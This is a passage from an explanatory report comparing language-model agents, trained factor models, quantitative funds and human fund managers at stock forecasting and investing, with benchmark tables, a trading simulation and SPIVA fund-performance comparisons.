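| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1 | 52.5 | 37.7 | 57.0 | +7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.9 | 52.6 | 37.6 | 56.3 | +6.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.0 | 45.8 | 40.3 | 58.5 | +8.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 62.3 | 46.6 | 34.1 | 53.8 | +6.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 62.1 | 49.9 | 34.5 | 57.1 | +1.7% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.4 | 50.5 | 37.9 | 61.7 | +8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.3 | 45.6 | 35.0 | 64.6 | +3.6% |
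| Kimi K3 | 58.2 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 58.7 | +7.2% |
| Step 5 Preview | 55.1 | 43.9 | 31.2 | 44.0 | |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.6 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 53.7 | +5.2% |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 42.6 | 38.5 | 33.4 | 50.9 | +2.5% |

The models differed much more in the quality of their research than in the accuracy of their forecasts. Overall scores spanned 25.5 points, while forecast accuracy spanned only 9.1. Astra scored 78.9 on gathering and reconciling evidence and 77.6 on valuation and investment decisions, so its weakness was in predicting what companies would do next.

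In one assignment, set on June 22, 2026, the agents had to forecast Tesla's deliveries, revenue and profit margin for the second quarter, which was about to end. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max each earned all 50 points for supporting analysis and none of the 50 for accuracy. Their calculations were correct and their recommendations followed from them, but all three assumed too few deliveries and too high a margin.

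The models also sometimes misinterpreted the figures they found. In one assignment, they had to work out whether the power company AEP needed less outside money after its operating cash flow had risen by $750 million. It needed more, because its investment spending had risen even more. All eleven models found the right figures in the accounts, but only five reached the right conclusion.

### What the trading results can show

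Only eight of the 86 assignments concern market trading. In these, the model predicts a share's future price or ranks shares by future return or volatility. DeepSeek V4 Pro led this category, averaging 7.6 points more than Astra, or about 61 points across the eight assignments. Each assignment is worth 100 points, so one badly missed answer could account for the whole gap. The category score also isn't a pure measure of stock picking, because it includes volatility forecasts. Volatility is much easier to predict than returns, since shares that have recently been volatile usually stay that way.

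The trading simulation used 20 assignments in which the researchers could compare the models' forecasts with analysts' estimates from before the cutoff. If a model forecast better results than the analysts did, the simulation bought the share, and if it forecast worse results, the simulation sold the share short. The simulation closed each position after the company published its figures, and it deducted trading and borrowing costs. The trades ran from March to August 2026. The researchers left out Step 5 Preview because it had only three usable forecasts.

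All ten remaining models made money and beat a strategy of always buying, which gained 1.2%. But the 20 trades cover only 11 companies. Four of them depended on the same McDonald's earnings report, and Alphabet, Apple and Tesla accounted for three each. With equal amounts in each trade, 20% of the money was in McDonald's, 15% in each of those three companies, and 5% in each of the other seven. If a typical share moved by 10% while the position was open, luck would typically move the total return by:

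10% × √(0.20² + 3 × 0.15² + 7 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.5%

The median model gained 6.3%, a little less than two standard errors above zero. All ten made a profit, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because they read the same documents and must often have made the same bets.

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that the models that did the best research weren't the best investors. In the table, the rank correlation between overall score and simulated return is 0.45, which could easily be chance with ten models. The correlation between forecast accuracy and return is 0.82, and the same five models rank highest on both. Some connection was likely because the trades used some of the same forecasts, but the result suggests that accuracy matters more to an investor than the quality of the supporting report.

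Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorized some outcomes despite the frozen archive. The three models' Tesla forecasts suggest that they hadn't memorized those outcomes, or at least didn't use them.

The researchers also gave Astra the same assignments with access to the open web and told it to respect the cutoffs. In 57% of its runs, including all eight market assignments, it received sources dated after the cutoff. One search limited to pages from before March 24, 2026 returned a July report containing the delivery figures Astra was supposed to predict. Astra's score for forecast accuracy rose only from 37.7 to 40.9, but a backtest with web search can't rely on date filters. Chen and Pu avoided this problem by collecting their forecasts live.

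### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Chinese news

Access to the right sources can also change a forecast. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 to predict the year-end 2024 share price and earnings per share of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Both models had training data that ended in mid-2024. They received only each company's name and stock code, and were told not to search the web.

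ChatGPT's forecasts were more optimistic than DeepSeek's and less accurate. Its price forecasts were 2.4 yuan higher on average, or 12.5% of the average share price, and its earnings forecasts were higher by 68% of average earnings. Its price errors were 12.3% larger and its earnings errors 67.8% larger.

The researchers attribute the gap to missing news. Over two years, the average company appeared in about 27 articles in their Chinese news database but fewer than two in their US one. The Chinese coverage was also more negative on balance. ChatGPT was most optimistic about companies whose bad news appeared mainly in Chinese sources. When good news appeared mainly in Chinese sources, ChatGPT could be more pessimistic than the other model.

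To test this explanation, Cao and colleagues gave both models summaries of the Chinese articles about each company. ChatGPT lowered its price forecasts by about 3.2 yuan, DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed, and the gap disappeared. Letting both models search the web narrowed the price gap by 78%. Writing the prompts in Mandarin narrowed it by only about a third, so the prompt language wasn't the main cause. For 5,844 US companies, the two models' forecasts didn't differ significantly.

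DeepSeek was still not a good forecaster of share prices. Zhang (2026), discussing *When LLMs Go Abroad* at a conference in Singapore, calculated that DeepSeek's average price error was about 8.8 yuan, or 42.5% of the average predicted price. The models had to work from memory, so some of the error may come from not knowing the current price. Zhang also pointed out that the experiment used a single forecast date and one model from each country, so other American and Chinese models may not differ in the same way.

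For picking stocks, the uneven errors matter more than the general optimism. A model can still rank shares correctly if it overestimates them all by 12%, but not if it is too optimistic about some companies and too pessimistic about others, depending on where journalists reported the news. The Tsinghua study kept this bias from affecting its agents by hiding names and leaving out news. The bias could matter once Zhu and colleagues add news and filings, especially if the American models have to rely on English sources.

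### Why the contrast with the Tsinghua study has no single cause

The model in Chen and Pu's test could read, but the test also differs from the Tsinghua study in almost every other respect, so reading may not explain the model's success.

| | Tsinghua study | Peking University study |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Prices and volumes, with names and dates hidden | Company names and the open web |
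| Shares | 300 large Chinese companies | About 1,000 large US companies |
| Who decides the trades | The model | A fixed rule based on the model's ratings |
| Holding period | Chosen by the model | One day in the main portfolio |
| Test period | January 2024 to April 2026, replayed | April 2025 to January 2026, live |
| Subtracted to find alpha | The common return and nine price and volume traits | Six standard US factors |
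| Trading costs | Apparently included in selection alpha | Not deducted from alpha |

Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the measured alpha. The fixed rule, for example, prevented the model from choosing bad position sizes, and the US factors may have removed too little of the market's rise. The number of companies also matters, because the best 20 of 1,000 are a more selective group than the best 20 of 300.

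Researchers could test how much web search adds by having one model rate the same companies twice each night, once with web search and once with only prices and volumes, and applying the same trading rule to both sets of ratings. Both portfolios would face the same market, so the difference between their returns would measure the value of the search. The test would have to run live, because in a later replay the model's training data might include the outcomes and the search might return pages published after the trading date.

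## Trained prediction models, the funds that use them, and human managers

A trained factor model learns everything it uses about companies and markets by fitting past data, whereas a language model uses what it learned from text and has had no special training in ranking shares.

Each training example pairs a share's traits on one day with the return that followed. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come as close as possible to the actual returns. In the simplest of the study's eighteen models, a share's score is a weighted sum:

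score(i,t) = b₁ × x(i,1,t) + b₂ × x(i,2,t) + … + b₉ × x(i,9,t)

The x values are share i's nine traits on day t, such as momentum and volatility, and training sets the weights b. Three hundred shares over 15 years give about a million examples. The decision trees and neural networks can also fit combinations of traits, such as momentum predicting returns only in shares with low volatility. After training, the fixed rule holds the 20 shares with the highest daily scores. Training took between five minutes and about four hours per model on a single Nvidia H800 chip.

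Zhu and colleagues give two start dates for the training data: 2015 in their introduction, and 2008 in their description of the experiment and their results table. Both versions end in 2022, before the test period, so the data cover either eight years or fifteen. Only the longer version includes the 2008 financial crisis.

### Fourteen of eighteen beat the index

The trained models traded through the same 27 months as the language models and paid the same trading costs.

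| | 18 trained models | 10 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the CSI 300 (+36.9%) | 14 | 5 |
| Highest return | +86.6% | +85.3% |
| Median return | +55.3% | +39.1% |
| Lowest return | +22.7% | −24.2% |
| Median worst fall | −11.5% | −29.2% |
| Median turnover | 28 | 38 |

SFM, the best of the trained models, is a neural network designed to separate slow price patterns from fast ones. It gained barely more than Qwen3.6-Plus but with far less risk. Its worst fall was 7.4%, against 24.5% for Qwen, and its volatility was about 15% a year, roughly half of Qwen's. An investor could have had about the same volatility as SFM by putting half the money into Qwen's portfolio and keeping the rest in cash, but would have made only half of Qwen's gain.

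The median result is a better guide than SFM's to what such models can do, because nobody could have known in January 2024 that SFM would come first. The order in the middle of the ranking means little, because with 20 equal holdings and a stock-specific volatility of 35% a year, luck typically moves a result by about 11 points over the test. The paper also gives only one result per model, even though a neural network trained twice from different random starting points can rank shares differently.

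All the models used the same nine inputs, training years and 20-share rule, and 15 of the 18 leaned the same way on every trait, so the fourteen wins are not fourteen independent confirmations.

More complex designs didn't reliably do better. Four methods that combine many decision trees took second to fifth place, ahead of the Transformer, which gained 60.4%. But their worst declines were larger than those of most of the neural networks. The simple linear model gained 29.6% and trailed the index.

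Zhu and colleagues reported no selection alpha for the trained models, but much of these models' gain was probably style. The models' nine input traits are the same nine that the study's attribution subtracts. If a model ranks shares by a weighted sum of those traits, the attribution will count nearly all its gain from the ranking as style. The other seventeen models could earn selection alpha only from what a weighted sum misses, such as combinations of traits or changes in them over time.

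### Calm shares and jumpy ones

The researchers compared the average tilts of the two groups. The table shows these tilts for eight of the nine traits, in standard deviations above or below the average share.

| Trait | Trained models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Price close to its 52-week high | +0.80 | +0.77 |
| Gains over the past year, without the last month | +0.34 | +0.40 |
| Price moves a lot for a given amount of trading | −0.34 | −0.32 |
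| Gains made overnight | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Gains made during trading hours | −0.12 | +1.06 |
| Volatility | −0.66 | +0.23 |
| Volume rises when the price does | −0.26 | +0.33 |
| Amount traded varies from day to day | −0.60 | +0.11 |

The trained models and the language models both bought shares that had risen for a long time and were easy to trade. Of these, the trained models chose shares with low volatility, while the language models favored somewhat volatile ones that had been rising during the trading day. China Construction Bank is an example of a low-volatility share, which the language model Step-3.5-Flash bought when names were visible, citing its 20-day gain of 11%, low volatility and small drawdown.

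Zhu and colleagues overstate the contrast between the two groups when they describe them as near mirror images on the traits where they differ. The language models were fairly close to average on volatility and on variation in trading, and their one extreme tilt was toward daytime gains. These are averages over ten agents, and an agent that owns most of the index can't tilt far in any direction, so some of the concentrated portfolios probably tilted much further.

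The tilt toward low-volatility shares probably explains much of the difference in worst falls, because these shares tend to fall less in a bad market. A mechanical rule that bought them would have provided some of the same protection.

The two groups also had very different evidence about which stock traits precede high returns. Each factor model had learned from hundreds of thousands of past cases what tended to follow high volatility or a sharp rise in price. The language models received recent prices but no such record, so they had to rely on general ideas about momentum and risk. A fairer test of judgment would give a language model either the data from before 2024 to study or the trained models' scores to improve on.

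### Chinese quantitative funds

Quantitative funds use computer models to choose shares, and they invest real money. China's long-only quantitative funds, which don't sell short, returned 44.7% in 2025 and beat funds run by human stock pickers by more than 20 percentage points, according to Hedgeweek's *AI-powered quant funds attract billions as Chinese investors shift from stock pickers*, which attributes the figures to the broker Citic Securities. 中财网's *AI量化基金吸金狂潮 规模一年翻逾倍* (2026) puts the lead at 20.3 points, the largest in recent years.

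The average may cover fewer funds than it seems to. Caixin's *Trading by Algorithm* (2025) has an AI-written digest that gives an almost identical return, 44.65%, but attributes it to the fund tracker Simuwang, dates it to October 2025, and applies it only to large quantitative managers. If both numbers come from the same source, the average leaves out smaller firms and perhaps the end of the year. It may also overrepresent successful firms, because a firm that does well attracts money and moves into the "large" group.

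The same digest estimates that nearly 30% of quantitative strategies in China used AI in 2025. Most of the rest presumably used older statistical methods, so AI can't account for all of the funds' lead. According to Hedgeweek, another broker, Guolian Minsheng Securities, attributes the leading firms' advantage to proprietary models, extensive data and engineering talent. The Tsinghua study's trained models used only nine public traits, so a fund's success wouldn't show that such simple models can do the same.

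The 20-point lead is also over human-run funds rather than an index. Subtracting it from the quantitative funds' return leaves about 24% for the human-run funds. *SPIVA Asia Ex-Japan Scorecard*, by Lee, Zhang and Di Gioia, reports a similar 2025 return of 23.0% for the S&P China A 300, an index of large Chinese companies. The quantitative funds therefore beat that index by about 22 points, but many of them buy smaller companies, whose returns can be very different.

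李 (2026) heads AI investing at the fund company Hongde. In *AI量化投资的实践与思考*, a talk at an investment forum in Shanghai, 李 splits quantitative funds' excess return into alpha and gains from styles such as small companies, value or growth. As more money follows the same strategies, alpha gets harder to find, but the style gains can grow because the new money pushes up the shares the funds already own. High returns during a boom in quantitative funds are therefore poor evidence of growing skill.

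李 also describes how funds tried one neural network after another, including the LSTM, GRU and Transformer designs, which are among the study's eighteen models. The improvements were smaller than expected, and it was hard to tell whether they came from the model, its inputs or an investment style that happened to be doing well. When shares of the smallest companies crashed in early 2024, some of the most finely tuned strategies fell the furthest.

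A longer record shows how much the results depend on the period.

| Period | Quantitative funds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | −8.6% | Onshore equity hedge funds lost 3% |
| September 2024 | About +20% | The market rose 22% |
| 2025 | +44.7% | Human-run funds gained about 24% |
| January to April 2026 | About 4% ahead of their indexes | The lead had more than halved from the year before |
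| October 2026 | Losses of over 10% in all six long-only groups | All six trailed their indexes |

The figures come from different trackers and don't always cover the same funds. The Express Tribune reported that funds following the small-company CSI 1000 index fell 14% in early 2024. Hedgeweek's *China quants lose ground as market shifts challenge models* (2024) covers the September rally, which left the long-only funds down 0.1% for the year to that point. Both episodes fall inside the Tsinghua study's test period, which also includes 2025.

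In the most recent setback, funds linked to the CSI 300 lost 11% in October 2026 and were down 8.5% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout*. Market-neutral funds, which use short positions to cancel out most of the market's movements, still lost 3% to 5%. Most of that loss must have come from the shares they chose or the investment styles they favored.

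Yet one group, the funds linked to the CSI 2000 index of small companies, had beaten its index by 18.5 points over the year as a whole, even after the October losses. Few analysts follow such companies, so a model may find more mispriced shares among them than among the 300 large companies in the Tsinghua study. But the lead came with considerable risk. Caixin's *AI产业链赛道拥挤 私募业绩分化* (2026) reported in June that quantitative products focused on the very smallest companies had suffered large losses.

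Fees affect the comparison with an index more than the comparison with human managers. If the reported returns are before fees and both kinds of hedge fund keep 20% of their gains, the quantitative funds' investors receive 35.8% instead of 44.7%, while the lead over human-run funds shrinks only from 20.3 to 16.2 points. Neither Hedgeweek nor 中财网 specifies whether the returns are before or after fees, or whether the averages include funds that closed. Averages that leave out failed funds will look too high, which matters in an industry that launched 6,296 new products in 2025.

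Some managers now want to use language models as assistants. 罗 and 夏 (2026), in *量化超额获取难度加大 业内称将探寻AI赋能与多策略新出路*, quote an investment manager at the firm Pingfanghe, who called 2026 a challenging year and plans to use AI agents to find new factors, manage risk and execute trades. In such a firm, trained models could still rank the shares, and a language model would help improve those models.

### An American fund that follows an AI's choices

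Since October 2017, US investors have been able to buy AI-selected shares through an exchange-traded fund, the Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ). The fund follows an index built by the company EquBot. Amplify ETFs lists 161 holdings, about $111 million in assets and a fee of 0.75% a year. Pensions & Investments' *AIEQ* describes a system on IBM's Watson platform that combines up to ten years of historical data with economic data and more than a million news articles and other sources. The system therefore uses text as well as prices, although its design predates ChatGPT.

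By October 30, 2026, the fund had gained 7.4% for the year and 73.6% over three years, according to ETF Central's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF*. ETF Database has figures for comparing it with similar funds as of mid-2026.

| Return per year | AIEQ | Average fund in its category |
|---|---|---|
| Past year | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Past three years | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Past five years | 6.6% | 4.7% |

AIEQ compares well with its category over three and five years, but the category is a mixed group of funds and a weak benchmark. The S&P 500's yearly returns compound to roughly 13% a year over the same five years, about twice what AIEQ earned. AIEQ's fee explains less than one percentage point of that gap. Some of the rest may be because AIEQ can also buy smaller companies, which lagged the S&P 500 for much of the period. Without a full breakdown of the causes, the gap doesn't prove that the system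 chose badly, but nine years of access to news and company data haven't produced an obvious advantage.

### How often human professionals beat their index

S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly counts how many professionally managed funds trail a suitable index. Its SPIVA scorecards use returns after expenses and include funds that later closed, which avoids two of the problems with the hedge fund averages. The next table adds the study's models for comparison.

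| Group | Period | Share that trailed the index |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese large-company funds | 2024 | 77% |
| Chinese large-company funds | 2025 | 43% |
| Chinese large-company funds | Three years to 2025 | 66% |
| Chinese large-company funds | Five years to 2025 | 53% |
| US large-company funds | 2025 | 79% |
| US large-company funds | First half of 2026 | 67% |
| *Ten language models* | January 2024 to April 2026 | 50% |
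| *Eighteen trained models* | January 2024 to April 2026 | 22% |

By this measure, the language models did about as well as Chinese fund managers. The comparison somewhat favors the models because they paid trading costs but no management fees. The periods and indexes also differ slightly.

Chinese fund managers did well in 2025. Lee and colleagues found that the average large-company fund returned 29.8%, almost 7 percentage points more than the index, and the top quarter of funds returned at least 41.5%, not far below the quantitative hedge funds' average. But materials companies rose 67.9% that year while real estate companies fell 22.7%, so a manager could get well ahead of the index by favoring the right industries. The scorecard doesn't separate the effect of such bets from that of choosing individual companies. Over three years, the average fund trailed the index, returning 7.3% a year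 against 8.9%. Lee and Zhang report in *SPIVA Asia Ex-Japan Mid-Year 2026* that most Chinese funds beat the index again in the first half of 2026.

American managers have a worse record. The two US figures in the table come from *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio), which notes that even a favorable market didn't help most funds in early 2026. *Measuring the Managers* (Indexology Blog, 2026) reports only three years out of 25 in which most large-company funds beat the S&P 500. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* quotes figures showing that 95.0% of all US stock funds trailed a broader index, the S&P 1500, over the 20 years to 2025.

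Some managers beat the index in any given year, but few do so consistently. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that only 4.5% of US large-company funds stayed in the top half of their group over a five-year period. By chance alone, 6.25% of funds that began in the top half would stay there for the next four years, assuming an even chance each year.
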